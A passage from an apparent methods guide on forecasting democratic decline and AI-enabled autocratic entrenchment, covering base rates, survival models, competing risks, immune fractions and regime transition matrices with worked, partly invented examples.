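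This criticism is mostly right, but it matters less for forecasting entrenchment than for forecasting healthy democracy. A democracy that loses some ground within five years has failed much less badly than one that returns to autocracy. A country that swings back and forth is badly governed, but its rulers keep losing power. If AI entrenched incumbents, one early sign would be that such countries stopped swinging and stayed autocratic.

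### Choosing comparison cases for rich, old democracies

The average democracy in these data is a poor guide to Canada's risk of decline. *State of the world 2023* (2024), another V-Dem study, finds that about 45 percent of autocratization episodes closely follow a period of democratization. According to Nord and Lindberg, more than half of all democracies, including Japan and Switzerland, have had no such episode since 1994. A forecast for rich, long-established democracies therefore needs a narrower group of comparable cases, usually called a reference class.

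Researchers have traditionally grouped countries by income to find a base rate. In the 1990s, Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that democracies became resilient to breakdown once average income passed about $6,000 a person (perhaps three times that at today's prices), as Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2020) recount in *Deterring Dictatorship*. For years this was one of the best-known findings in the study of democracy, and it made the risk of breakdown in rich countries look close to zero.

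The evidence that wealth protects democracy now looks weaker. Boese and colleagues (2021) found that richer democracies were less likely to start declining, but that once a decline had begun, income had no clear link to whether democracy survived. Strong courts and long experience of democracy were associated with resilience at both stages. The result on income is tentative because only 19 democracies in their data stopped a decline before breakdown, and a modest benefit from wealth could easily go undetected in so few cases.

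Hungary is a more direct challenge. When Viktor Orbán took office in 2010, it was a liberal democracy well above the old income threshold. V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy from 2018, though a dataset with a lower bar for democracy might not record a breakdown. Nord and colleagues count Greece, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States as in decline at the end of 2025, though all four were still democracies.

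A forecaster might nonetheless draw up a class of rich, old democracies and find no breakdowns in 1,000 country-years (say, 25 countries followed for 40 years). The base rate could still be above zero, because a rare event can easily fail to occur in a sample of that size. If the true yearly chance of a breakdown is p, the chance of seeing none in N country-years is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. That chance drops to 5 percent when pN is about 3, so with 95 percent confidence, p is below roughly 3/N.

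Twenty-five countries with no breakdowns in 40 years give 1,000 country-years, which puts the upper bound on each country's annual risk at 0.3 percent. At that rate, a particular country would have almost a 6 percent chance of breaking down within 20 years, and there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one of the 25 does. The clean record therefore doesn't rule out a substantial risk.

The bound is an upper limit, so it shouldn't be used as the forecast. One way to get a best guess is the mathematician Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of events and divides by N + 2. That gives about 0.1 percent a year here.

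Even the ceiling may be too low, because the formula assumes that the country-years are independent. Most of these countries were allies that traded with each other and relied on American protection, so forty years of peace in both Belgium and the Netherlands provides less evidence than eighty independent country-years would. If the 1,000 country-years carry only as much information as 200 independent ones, the ceiling is 1.5 percent a year.

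Forecasters may also be tempted to define the class after seeing which democracies survived. A forecaster who excludes Hungary as not "old" enough will find no breakdowns, but only because of that choice. Including Hungary doubles the best guess from 1,000 country-years to about 0.2 percent and raises the upper bound from 3/N to about 4.7/N. Any bound from past data also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which someone worried about advanced AI doubts.

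The choice of reference class can matter a lot for the United States, because it is both a rich, old democracy and a democracy in steep decline.

| Reference class | Yearly chance of breakdown | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, old democracies (ceiling from 1,000 quiet country-years) | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| All democracies, 1993–2019 | 1.4% | 7% |
| Democracies already in decline, 1993–2019 | 12% | 47% |

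The first row leaves out what has happened since January 2025, and the last leaves out two centuries of elections. A forecaster who gave the two rows equal weight would put the chance of breakdown within five years at about 24 percent. One reason to go lower is that Nord and colleagues still rated the electoral side of American democracy as stable in 2025. A reason to go higher is that Nord and Lindberg still listed the United States in January 2025 as a country that had stopped a decline before breakdown, and a year later V-Dem recorded a new and much steeper decline. Reasonable people could choose quite different weights, and that choice would change the forecast more than any plausible error in the rates.

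## Fitting a survival model

A survival model uses all the regimes at once to estimate how the hazard changes with each characteristic, such as age, income or regime type. A base rate gives every country in a reference class the same risk, and making a separate class for every combination of characteristics soon leaves too few cases in each. If the government's use of AI is one of the characteristics, the survival model also estimates how much AI changes the hazard, though that estimate can be wrong for several reasons.

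### One row per regime-year

The data is a table with one row for each regime in each year. Each row contains the regime's age, facts about the country such as its average income, and a 1 if the regime ended that year or a 0 if it didn't. Tunisia's regime took power in 1956 and fell in 2011, so it has a 0 in every year until a 1 in 2011. China's regime has had only zeros since 1949. Censored regimes such as China's contribute the years they have survived so far.

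The contents of the table depend heavily on how researchers define a regime. Geddes and colleagues count the Iranian monarchy as a single regime, but *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) splits it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953. Where the two datasets overlap, Geddes and colleagues have 487 autocratic regimes and democratic periods, while Djuve and colleagues have 925 regimes. Regimes in the Djuve dataset are much shorter-lived on average, so a forecast question that names one dataset needs a model fitted to that dataset.

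Political scientists used to analyse such tables with an ordinary logit, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, which treats China in 2016 and China in 2017 as unrelated observations. Beck, Katz and Tucker (1997), in *Beyond Ordinary Logit*, warned that this can give misleading results. They pointed out that a table of yearly zeros and ones is really survival data grouped by year, so the analyst should let the risk depend on how long the regime has lasted. A common version of the model is:

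log(h / (1 − h)) = a + b·x + c₁t + c₂t² + c₃t³

Here h is the hazard for one regime in one year. The left-hand side is the log odds, the logarithm of the chance of falling divided by the chance of not falling. Using log odds keeps h between 0 and 1 for any value of the right-hand side. The variable x is a characteristic of the regime, coded for example as 1 if its police use AI surveillance nationwide and 0 if they don't, and b is how much that characteristic shifts the log odds. The variable t is the regime's age in years, and the three c terms let the hazard rise and fall with age. The constant a sets the general level. A real model would have several x's, each with its own b.

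A computer fits the model by searching for the values of a, b and the c's that make the actual table most probable. The table's probability is the product of the probabilities of its rows, which are h for a row with a 1 and 1 − h for a row with a 0.

Researchers have disagreed about the age terms. An analyst could give every age its own term, but if no regime in the data fell at age 37, the model would estimate zero risk at that age. *Back to the Future* (Carter and Signorino, 2010) showed that such terms can cause estimation problems and recommended t, t² and t³ as a simple alternative. *Time is Not A Theoretical Variable* (Beck, 2010), a short reply, questioned whether a cubic is the best choice and whether the age pattern has any substantive interpretation.

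Beck's doubt about interpretation matters for long-range forecasts because age itself doesn't make a regime fall. Something that comes with age, such as the death of the founding generation, changes the risk, and it may happen at a different age in the next regime. A cubic can also be unreliable at extreme ages, and one very old regime can change the fitted curve for all the others. Frantz and colleagues date Oman's monarchy from 1741, so it was 276 years old in 2017 and its t³ was about 21 million.

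Frantz and colleagues' model of autocratic collapse has the same components, with digital repression as the x of interest, but it fits a more flexible curve than the logit. It also accounts for income, the calendar year, how active citizens are online, the government's technical capacity, and whether a senior officer or an established party leads the regime.

### From a coefficient to a 20-year forecast

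Suppose a fitted model gives b = −0.5 (an invented number) for nationwide AI surveillance, and an autocracy has the average hazard of 3.8 percent a year.

1. Its odds of falling this year are 0.038 / 0.962, or 0.0395.
2. Surveillance multiplies the odds by e^(−0.5), or 0.61, which gives 0.0240.
3. Converting back, the hazard is 0.0240 / 1.0240, or 2.3 percent.
4. The hazard ratio is 2.3 / 3.8, or about 0.62.
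5. The chance of falling within 20 years is 1 − 0.977^20, or about 38 percent, compared with 54 percent without surveillance.

The 0.61 in step 2 is an odds ratio, which is close to the hazard ratio only because collapse is rare. If a regime had a 50 percent chance of falling each year, the same b would cut that chance to about 38 percent, a hazard ratio of 0.76.

A more common mistake is to apply the hazard ratio directly to the 20-year figure. This gives 0.62 × 54, or 33 percent, which is too low. Halving a regime's yearly risk reduces its chance of falling over a long period by less than half, because many of the regimes spared in one year fall in a later one.

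The calculation also assumes that the hazard stays constant for 20 years. If it varies with age, the forecaster has to work out each year's hazard and multiply the 20 yearly probabilities of survival. If the x's vary too, the forecaster also has to predict them, so a model that includes economic growth needs a growth forecast for each of the 20 years.

The uncertainty in b matters even more. With about 40 collapses, a standard error of 0.35 would not be unusual. The 95 percent range for b would then be about −1.19 to 0.19, which corresponds to a 20-year chance of collapse between 21 and 61 percent. A forecaster who reports only the 38 percent hides the possibility that surveillance makes no difference, or even makes collapse more likely.

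### The Cox and Weibull models

The logit requires the analyst to choose a formula for the effect of age. The Cox model avoids that choice. Its hazard is:

h(t) = h₀(t) · e^(b·x)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the hazard at age t for a regime with x = 0, and it can have any shape. The hazard ratio is e^b.

The model estimates b by comparing each regime that fell with all the regimes that could have fallen at the same age. Suppose four regimes have reached age 12, two with AI surveillance and two without, and one of the two without it falls. If surveillance makes no difference, that regime had a 1 in 4 chance of being the one to fall. If surveillance halves the hazard, the chance was 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 1 in 3. So this fall is slight evidence that surveillance protects regimes. The baseline hazard at age 12 is the same for all four regimes and cancels out, so b can be estimated without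 knowing it. The estimate combines these comparisons across every fall in the data.

The Cox model suits an analyst who mainly wants the hazard ratio and has no theory about regime age. For yearly data, a close relative of the logit with a separate term for every age gives the same hazard ratio. In its basic form, the Cox model assumes that this ratio is the same at every age, which could easily be false here. Surveillance might help a new junta that doesn't know who its enemies are much more than it helps a monarchy that has watched the same families for a century. An analyst can check the assumption by letting b differ between young and old regimes.

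The weakness of the Cox model for forecasting is that it gives no formula for the baseline hazard at ages that no regime in the data has reached. The Weibull model supplies one:

h(t) = λ·k·t^(k−1) · e^(b·x)

The scale λ sets the overall level of risk, and the shape k determines how the risk changes with age. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the regime gets older if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. A forecaster can use the survival function, S(t) = e^(−λ·t^k·e^(b·x)), to calculate the chance that a regime lasts 20 years or 200.

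That convenience carries a risk. For example, 68 percent of regimes can last at least ten years in both a Weibull model with k = 1 and one with k = 0.7.

| Years in power | Surviving if k = 1 | Surviving if k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 68% |
| 20 | 46% | 53% |
| 50 | 14% | 30% |
| 100 | 2% | 14% |

The two values of k might be hard to tell apart with ten years of data, but a regime is seven times as likely to last a century under the second.

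All three models can also test whether a factor matters more in some circumstances than in others. For example, *Economic Performance, Institutional Intermediation, and Democratic Survival* (Bernhard, Nordstrom and Reenock, 2001) modelled how long democracies lasted between 1919 and 1995 to see whether some types of democracy are better protected than others under given economic conditions. To test whether AI surveillance improves a regime's chance of survival more during a recession, a forecaster could likewise add a term that multiplies the surveillance variable by the recession variable.

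### Separate hazards for separate exit routes

The models so far use a single hazard for all the ways a regime can end, such as a coup, a revolution or a lost election. But a factor can prevent one kind of ending without preventing the others. A competing-risks model gives each kind its own hazard and its own coefficients, and the total hazard is their sum. With yearly data, the analyst replaces the 0 or 1 in each row with one of several outcomes, such as "survived", "coup" or "protest". With a Cox model, the analyst fits a separate model for each kind of ending and treats regimes that ended in another way as censored on the date they ended.

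Applying Frantz and colleagues' shares for 2001 to 2017 to a total hazard of collapse of 3.8 percent a year for autocracies gives roughly 0.3 points from coups, 0.9 from protests, 0.9 from elections and 1.7 from everything else. Suppose AI surveillance halves the risk from protests and changes nothing else. The total hazard falls only to about 3.4 percent a year, and the chance of collapse within 20 years from 54 to 50 percent. Even if surveillance ended successful protest completely, the 20-year chance would still be 45 percent. If it halved the risk from protests but doubled the risk of coups, perhaps by making the head of the security service too powerful, the two effects would nearly cancel.

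Djuve and colleagues show that the routes by which regimes end have different causes. They sort regime endings into 14 categories, of which coups and changes guided by incumbents are the most common. Low income is strongly related to breakdown through popular uprisings, while a mixture of democratic and autocratic features predicts coups and incumbent-guided changes. An analyst who lumped the routes together would get an average of these effects, and the average would shift whenever the mix of routes changed, as it did when coups became rarer after the Cold War.

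Ko Maeda's *Two Modes of Democratic Breakdown* (2010) applies a competing-risks model to the two main ways democracies break down, overthrow by outsiders such as the army and takeover by an elected leader. Maeda and some other researchers link presidential systems to a higher risk of breakdown, while others find no effect. Pooling the two modes could explain some of that disagreement. A presidential constitution might help an elected leader take over without making a coup more likely, and the effect in a pooled model would then depend on how many of the breakdowns in the sample were coups.

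Milan Svolik's *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014) reaches a more worrying result. It looks for an age at which a new democracy's risk of breakdown drops sharply and stays low, analyzing coups and takeovers by incumbents separately. It finds such an age for coups but not for takeovers by incumbents.

So a long democratic history is good evidence against a coup but much weaker evidence against a takeover by an elected incumbent. Suppose, for illustration, that a young democracy has a 2 percent yearly risk of a coup and a 1 percent risk of an incumbent takeover, and that an older democracy has the same takeover risk but a coup risk of only 0.2 percent. If AI doubled the takeover risk, the young democracy's total risk would rise by a third, from 3 to 4 percent, and the older democracy's would rise by more than 80 percent, from 1.2 to 2.2 percent. A pooled model that applied the same hazard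 ratio to both democracies would miss this difference.

Competing-risks models are usually used to estimate what would happen if one of the ways a regime can end were closed off, which requires assuming that the risk from the others would stay the same. That assumption might have been wrong for Egypt in 2011. The army removed Mubarak because of the protests, so surveillance that prevented the protests might have prevented the coup too. Elsewhere, preventing protests might make a coup more likely, because generals who can no longer wait for the public to remove a failing dictator might decide to do it themselves. More data can't solve this problem, because nobody observes how a regime would have ended if it had not ended the way it did. Forecasters therefore have to judge case by case how closing off one route would affect the others.

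### Regimes that never end

In a model with a constant hazard above zero, every regime ends eventually. Djuve and colleagues take this view in their opening sentence: "All political regimes eventually die". People who worry about permanent AI-enabled dictatorship think that this could stop being true, and there is a survival model that can represent their view:

S(t) = p + (1 − p)·S₀(t)

The immune fraction p is the share of regimes that will never end, and S₀(t) is the survival function of the rest. Medical statisticians use the same formula for diseases in which treatment cures some patients and only delays death in others.

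*Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (Svolik 2008) applied this approach to democracies. Political scientists often call a democracy consolidated once it no longer faces a serious risk of reverting to autocracy. A surviving democracy may have consolidated or may just have been lucky so far, and nobody can observe which. Svolik's model jointly estimates the chance that a democracy is consolidated and the timing of reversals among democracies that aren't. Any democracy that broke down must have been unconsolidated, while a surviving one is more likely to be consolidated the longer it has lasted.

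Svolik found that a country's level of economic development, its type of executive and the kind of autocracy it had before affected whether its democracy consolidated, but not how soon an unconsolidated democracy broke down. Only recessions were related to that timing. He also found that earlier models had badly underestimated the risk to young democracies and overestimated the risk to old ones, and concluded that many existing democracies had consolidated.

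Svolik's later result on incumbents makes that conclusion less comforting, since it suggests that much of the immunity was to coups, which did not protect Hungary's democracy from its own incumbent. In such a model, "immune" can only mean immune to the dangers that were common in the period the data cover.

For autocracies, the formula separates two kinds of entrenchment. AI could make regimes last longer but not forever, in which case S₀(t) declines more slowly, or it could make some regimes permanent, in which case p is above zero. The two have very different practical consequences but produce almost the same data for a long time. The table gives the share of regimes still in power under three sets of assumptions.

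| Years in power | All regimes at 3.5% a year | 30% immune, the rest at 5.8% | 30% at 0.2%, the rest at 5.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 82% | 82% |
| 15 | 59% | 59% | 58% |
| 30 | 34% | 42% | 40% |
| 50 | 17% | 34% | 31% |
| 100 | 3% | 30% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 30% | 4% |

If a researcher follows 100 regimes for 15 years, about 59 will survive whether or not 30 of them are immortal. The expected counts differ slightly at year five, but chance alone could easily move the count by four in either direction. Fifty years of data would usually be enough to tell the first two columns of percentages apart, but even a century would not reliably distinguish the last two, which differ in whether the most durable regimes have a hazard of zero or one in 500.

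Some old autocracies have long records, but these come from before their governments had AI. An effect of AI has to be estimated from the years since a government adopted it, and there are rarely more than 15. Any estimate of p for autocracies with AI would therefore depend almost entirely on the shape the analyst assumed for S₀(t), and a standard confidence interval would not include the uncertainty about that shape.

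Under the second set of assumptions, the chance that a regime of age t is immune is p / S(t). This formula would have been badly wrong about two past regimes. Communist rule in Russia was 73 years old in 1990, and the formula would have given it a 97 percent chance of being permanent one year before it ended. Mexico's ruling party, which Frantz and colleagues date from 1915, would have had a 98 percent chance in 1999, the year before it lost power. China's regime is now 77 years old and also gets 98 percent. With a constant hazard of 3.5 percent a year, it has about an even chance of falling in the next 20 years.

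A forecaster can often leave the question open. The first two sets of assumptions give a new regime a 49 percent and a 51 percent chance of lasting 20 years, so a forecast for the 2040s hardly depends on p. A forecast over a century depends almost entirely on it. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance to the model with immune regimes, and 90 percent to the constant hazard, should expect about 5.6 percent of new regimes to last 100 years. More than half of that figure comes from the model they consider unlikely. At that range, a forecaster has to present p as a judgement and argue for it, for instance by discussing whether AI could help a regime survive the death of its leader.

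### Common errors

A model can also misjudge current risk, most often because the analyst reads a falling hazard as a sign that regimes get safer with age. Suppose equal numbers of military regimes and monarchies start out together, with constant annual hazards of 13 and 2 percent. As the military regimes fall, the overall hazard drops from 7.5 percent in the first year to about 4.6 percent after ten years and 2.9 percent after 20. A model that leaves out regime type would put a 20-year-old military regime's annual risk at 2.9 percent, when it is actually 13 percent.

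If the estimated effect of a regime's age shrinks as the analyst adds more information about the regimes, the remaining effect may also reflect differences the model leaves out. To allow for such differences, the analyst can give each regime an unobserved multiplier on its hazard, called frailty, and estimate how much the multipliers vary. But frailty and a real effect of age can produce the same pattern, and because most regimes end only once, the two are hard to separate without further assumptions. An immune fraction is an extreme case of frailty in which some regimes have a multiplier of zero.

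A cruder survivorship error is to set x to 1 for every regime that ever adopted AI surveillance. China's decades of survival before the technology existed then count as survival with AI, while every regime that fell in the 1970s has x = 0. The estimate would therefore exaggerate how much AI protects regimes. Instead, x should change from 0 to 1 in the year of adoption, so that a regime's earlier years count as years without AI.

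Reverse causation is harder to fix. In Cambodia, the government blocked Facebook and set up a "Cyber War Team" after mass protests against the 2013 election. Surveillance will seem to cause instability if its main buyers are threatened governments, and to prevent instability if they are secure ones.

The ratings alone can make an effect look like a cause. Frantz and colleagues note that experts recorded a large drop in digital repression in Tunisia between 2010 and 2011. The drop resulted from the regime's fall, but a model that matched each year's repression with the same year's outcome would make low repression look like a cause of the fall. They therefore use the previous year's rating. This solves the Tunisian problem but not the Cambodian one, because a government can see trouble coming more than a year ahead. Researchers can check for this by testing whether next year's surveillance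 purchases predict this year's unrest. A purchase can't cause unrest that came before it, so a clear link would mean that governments are buying in response to unrest, or that something else is causing both.

Many researchers deal with lasting differences between countries by using fixed effects, which give each unit its own constant in place of the shared a. The model then compares each unit only with itself at other times. This works well for common events and badly for rare ones. If a regime never falls, its best-fitting constant is minus infinity and it provides no information about b, so a logit with fixed effects drops it. Jacob Model (2014) described this problem on a mailing list for users of the statistics program Stata, after some companies dropped out of an analysis because the event never happened to them. The problem is worse in a study of entrenchment, because a model with a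 constant for each regime would discard all 53 autocracies on Frantz and colleagues' list that were still in power in 2017, including China, Saudi Arabia and North Korea.

The regimes that remain would be misleading too. A regime falls only once, in its final year. If surveillance is growing steadily everywhere, it will be at its highest in the year each regime falls, so it will appear to predict collapse in a model that compares regimes only with themselves. Anything else that rises steadily, such as worldwide smartphone sales, would appear to predict it just as well. To avoid this, the model has to include regimes that had just as much surveillance in the same years and didn't fall.

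One way to keep the regimes that never fell is to penalise extreme constants, so that the estimates for those regimes are very low but finite. In their models of protest, Frantz and colleagues instead add each regime's average on every explanatory variable, which separates changes within a regime from differences between regimes. This also keeps the regimes that never fell, but it assumes that the averages capture whatever lasting differences matter. If they don't capture the unusual loyalty of a regime's army, for example, its cameras could still appear to be keeping it in power.

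## Modelling moves between regime types

A survival model estimates when a regime will end, but not what will replace it. That is enough to forecast whether a particular ruling party will stay in power. It can't forecast how many countries will be autocracies in 2040, because one autocracy may replace another and a new democracy may not last.

A country can stay autocratic for much longer than a single autocratic regime lasts. If autocratic regimes have a 3.8 percent chance of falling each year, half fall within about 18 years. But Klimm (2022), in *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, estimated that it would take 69 years for half of the most autocratic countries to become even slightly democratic. Part of the gap exists because new autocracies replace many of those that fall. The two figures also come from different data, and Klimm's starts from the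 most autocratic countries.

A transition model sorts countries into a few regime types and estimates the yearly chance that a country of one type will move to each of the others.

### Building a transition matrix

The basic method is to take every year in which a country started as a given regime type and calculate the share in which it had become each of the other types a year later. Epstein, Bates and colleagues did this in *Democratic Transitions* (2006) for 169 countries between 1960 and 2000. They used the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10, and classified countries scoring 0 or below as autocracies, 1 to 7 as partial democracies, and 8 or above as full democracies.

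| Type in one year | Autocracy a year later | Partial democracy a year later | Full democracy a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 3,121 (97.3%) | 66 (2.1%) | 22 (0.7%) |
| Partial democracy | 49 (6.4%) | 695 (90.4%) | 25 (3.3%) |
| Full democracy | 16 (1.1%) | 12 (0.8%) | 1,496 (98.2%) |

The percentages form the transition matrix. Partial democracies were by far the least stable type, and almost 40 percent had changed type after five years.

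Applying the matrix twice gives a two-year forecast. An autocracy can be a full democracy after two years by changing directly in the first year and not changing again, by changing directly in the second year, or by passing through partial democracy. The probabilities of these routes add up to about 1.4 percent.

V-Dem's scale has four types, so its matrix has sixteen entries. To fill them in, an analyst has to follow each country from year to year, because yearly totals show only net change. Nord and colleagues count 45 liberal democracies in 2009 and 31 in 2025, but that net loss of 14 could mean that 14 countries left the category and none joined, or that 30 left and 16 joined. The following invented counts show what an analyst might find in 1,000 country-years of each type.

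| Type in one year | Closed autocracy | Electoral autocracy | Electoral democracy | Liberal democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | 950 | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Electoral autocracy | 20 | 950 | 30 | 0 |
| Electoral democracy | 2 | 14 | 964 | 20 |
| Liberal democracy | 0 | 0 | 15 | 985 |

To reduce the four regime types to two, the analyst weights each type's yearly chances of change by the number of countries of that type. At the end of 2025 there were 35 closed and 57 electoral autocracies. If their yearly chances of becoming democracies are 0.5 and 3 percent respectively, about 1.9 of these 92 countries would do so each year, or 2 percent. There were also 56 electoral and 31 liberal democracies. About 0.9 of these 87 countries would become autocracies each year, or 1 percent.

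### The long-run share of democracies

Call the yearly chance that an autocracy becomes a democracy a, and the yearly chance that a democracy becomes an autocracy d. If a share s of countries are democracies this year, next year's share is:

s(1 − d) + (1 − s)a

The share stops changing when the two flows are equal, so that s·d = (1 − s)·a. Solving for s gives the long-run share, a / (a + d), which is 67 percent when a is 2 percent and d is 1 percent. Countries would still be changing type at that point, with democracies lasting 100 years on average and autocracies lasting 50.

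If AI halved a, the long-run share would fall to 50 percent. If AI also doubled d, it would fall to 33 percent. But the actual share would change slowly, because the gap between it and the long-run share shrinks each year by a fraction a + d. At the first set of rates, that fraction is 3 percent, so half the gap closes in about 23 years. The table starts from the 87 democracies among 179 countries at the end of 2025, or 49 percent.

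| Yearly chances | Democracies in 2040 | Democracies in 2100 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2%, d = 1% | 55% | 65% | 67% |
| a = 1%, d = 1% | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| a = 1%, d = 2% | 43% | 35% | 33% |

In the second row, the world has about 88 democracies in 2040, almost the same as today but about 11 fewer than if AI had no effect. Comparing the 2040 count only with today's would miss that difference.

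A regime type's share of countries can move away from its long-run value for decades before approaching it. Klimm built a matrix for all 21 scores on the Polity scale from data for 1800 to 2018. In the long run, a little under half of countries would be full democracies and a little over a quarter would be autocracies. But the shares would take about 400 years to come within 1 percent of those values, and the autocratic share would rise until 2063 before it fell. It would rise at first because the world had many partial democracies in 2018, and in the short term these were more likely to become autocracies than full democracies. Klimm advises against reading such dates as exact forecasts.

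Merging types can also distort the long-run forecast. The invented four-type matrix gives a long-run democratic share of 76 percent, compared with 67 percent after merging. In the full matrix, more democracies become liberal over time and the average risk of breakdown falls, while the two-type model keeps that risk at today's level. The distortion is smaller in the counts by Epstein and colleagues. Their three-type matrix implies that 54 percent of countries would be partial or full democracies in the long run, compared with 49 percent if those two types are merged first.

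### Giving each move its own causes

Counting gives every autocracy the same chance of becoming a democracy. A dynamic logit or probit model lets that chance depend on the country's circumstances. Its simplest form is:

P(autocracy this year) = F(β₀ + β₁x + β₂A + β₃Ax)

A is 1 if the country was an autocracy last year and 0 if it was a democracy, and x is a characteristic of the country, such as average income or the use of AI surveillance. F is a curve that turns any number into a probability. It is the logistic curve in a logit model and the cumulative normal distribution in a probit model.

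The last term allows x to affect the two moves differently. The effect of x is β₁ for a country that was a democracy last year and β₁ + β₃ for one that was an autocracy.

The test of whether AI surveillance helps autocracies last is whether β₁ + β₃ is zero, since β₃ measures only how the effect differs between autocracies and democracies. Suppose AI surveillance has β₁ = 0.7 and β₃ = 0 in a logit. It would double the yearly chance that a democracy breaks down, from 1 to 2 percent, and halve the chance that an autocracy democratizes, from 2 to 1 percent. An analyst who tested only β₃ would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that AI surveillance doesn't help autocracies last.

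According to Epstein and colleagues, this mistake appears in one of the most influential books on democratization, *Democracy and Development* (2000) by Adam Przeworski and three co-authors. The book argued that higher income helps democracies survive but does not help autocracies become democratic. In one of its models, the reported p-value for income's effect on leaving autocracy was 0.484, which suggests no clear effect. Testing the correct sum gave 0.004, which is strong evidence of an effect. In another model, which included more variables, an effect had looked certain, but the same correction raised its p-value to 0.445. So the correction removed the book's main evidence without establishing the opposite conclusion.

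Epstein and colleagues then fitted their own model with three regime types. Higher income was linked to leaving autocracy and, much more strongly, to remaining a full democracy. Past reversals of democracy made full democracies more likely to become less democratic and autocracies more likely to become more democratic. A model with a single effect for each variable would have averaged these opposite effects and might have produced an estimate near zero. Epstein and colleagues found very little that predicted which way partial democracies would go, which is unfortunate because moves into or out of that category made up 80 percent of all transitions.

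Researchers still disagree about how income affects moves into and out of democracy. Boix and Stokes (2003) extended the data back to the mid-nineteenth century and found that income had a large effect on moves into democracy. Acemoglu, Robinson and colleagues (2009), in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, found that the link disappeared in both directions once they allowed for lasting differences between countries. Debowicz et al. (2025), in *Income and the eventual rise of democracy*, write that deep contradictions persist. Income has been measured for far longer than AI use, so a few years of data on AI are unlikely to settle how AI affects moves in either direction.

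### Lock-in as an absorbing state

In a transition matrix, the counterpart of an immune regime is an absorbing state, a type that countries can enter but never leave.

Suppose a is 2 percent and d is 1 percent, and each ordinary autocracy also has a 0.1 percent chance a year of becoming "locked". The table shows what share of the world's countries would be locked, starting from today's mix of regimes, for three different yearly chances that a locked autocracy becomes ordinary again.

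| Years from now | No chance of leaving | 0.01% chance of leaving | 0.1% chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 75 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 28% | 27% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 76% | 25% |
| Long run | 100% | 77% | 25% |

If locked autocracies never end, every country in this model eventually becomes one, however small the yearly chance of entering. This includes today's democracies, because each has some chance of becoming an ordinary autocracy and then a locked one. But if countries have a 0.1 percent chance of leaving a locked autocracy, only a quarter are locked in the long run, and half are democracies.

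In the long run, the ratio of locked to ordinary autocracies depends on the chance of entering the locked state relative to the chance of leaving it. If entering is ten times as likely as leaving, there will be ten times as many locked autocracies as ordinary ones. As with the immune fraction, whether a regime is permanent or only very durable hardly matters for a forecast to 2100, but it can determine a forecast about the very distant future.

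If democracies and autocracies each had a 0.1 percent yearly chance of becoming permanent, about two-thirds of countries would end up as permanent democracies. So someone who argues that lock-in will make the world autocratic has to explain both why lock-in is possible and why autocracy is easier to lock in than democracy.

Counting past transitions can't settle whether any regime type is an absorbing state, one that regimes never leave. Plain counting gives a probability of zero to any move that has never happened, so a type with no recorded exits looks permanent. Klimm avoids this with a relative of Laplace's rule, adding 1/21 of an imaginary case to the count in every cell before calculating the percentages. For a type with 100 country-years on record and no exits, this method would give about a 0.9 percent chance of ending each year, while plain counting would give none. An analyst who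 created a new category for autocracies with AI-run security forces would face the same problem, and the choice of method would determine whether those regimes looked permanent.

### Does history matter?

A basic transition model assumes that a country's chances of moving to another regime type depend only on its current type. Statisticians call this the Markov property. It implies that a democracy restored last year is as safe as one that has lasted a century.

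Klimm tested the assumption by comparing models that used only the current Polity score with models that also used up to six earlier years. Two standard criteria, which reward a good fit and penalize complexity, favoured the current score alone. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because adding earlier years in this way makes the model much more complex. With 21 scores, a model that uses one year has 420 probabilities to estimate, and a model that uses two has 8,820. The criteria could therefore favour the current score alone even if a simpler form of memory, such as the age of the regime, mattered a lot.

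There is good evidence that simpler forms of history dependence matter. Randahl finds that a regime change is most likely soon after the previous one, and Epstein and colleagues' result on past reversals is further evidence.

*Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) uses V-Dem data from 1900 to 2021 to place countries on a two-dimensional map. One dimension runs from autocracy to democracy, and the other reflects a trade-off between electoral capabilities and civil liberties. The paper measures how long each country stayed in roughly the same place. Most stays were short, but a few were extremely long. Under the fitted curve, about half of the stays that reach 10 years also reach 20, and about half of those that reach 50 also reach 100. The longer a stay has already lasted, the more likely it is under this curve to last another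 ten years, which would not be true if the chance of leaving were constant.

As with a falling hazard, the cause could be stability that builds up with time or a mixture of stable and unstable countries. Either is a problem for a model that gives every country the same transition matrix. Switzerland stayed in the democratic part of the map throughout, while Hungary crossed much of it. A long-run democratic share of 67 percent therefore doesn't mean we should expect Switzerland to be an autocracy for a third of its future.

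Possible remedies are to split the types, for instance into new and old democracies, or to give each group of countries its own transition matrix. Klimm estimated matrices for individual countries with at least 150 years of data and projected mostly autocratic futures for Oman, Iran and China and mostly democratic ones for Switzerland, Canada and the United States. But a single country has few transitions from which to estimate a matrix. The American result mainly reflects two centuries without a breakdown, and the data stop in 2018.

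### Do the rates stay the same?

Klimm also compared matrices for periods starting in 1800, 1850, 1900 and 1950. They were very similar, but all four periods ended in 2018, so they shared almost seventy years of data. When Klimm used separate periods, full democracy was still the most common type in the long run, but the matrix from before the Second World War implied more autocracies than the one from after the Cold War.

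Uhlig and colleagues found larger shifts. Early in the twentieth century, countries that mixed democratic and autocratic features, including some monarchies and colonies, were among the most stable, but by mid-century such countries no longer were. The most autocratic countries became very stable between 1960 and 1990 and have become less stable since. Some of this recent decline may be an artefact of censoring, because the calculation leaves out stays that had not yet ended.

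A forecaster can model changing transition rates by using one matrix for the years to 2030 and another for the 2030s. Justifying the second matrix is harder, since past data can only show how much the rates have changed before.

### Countries change together

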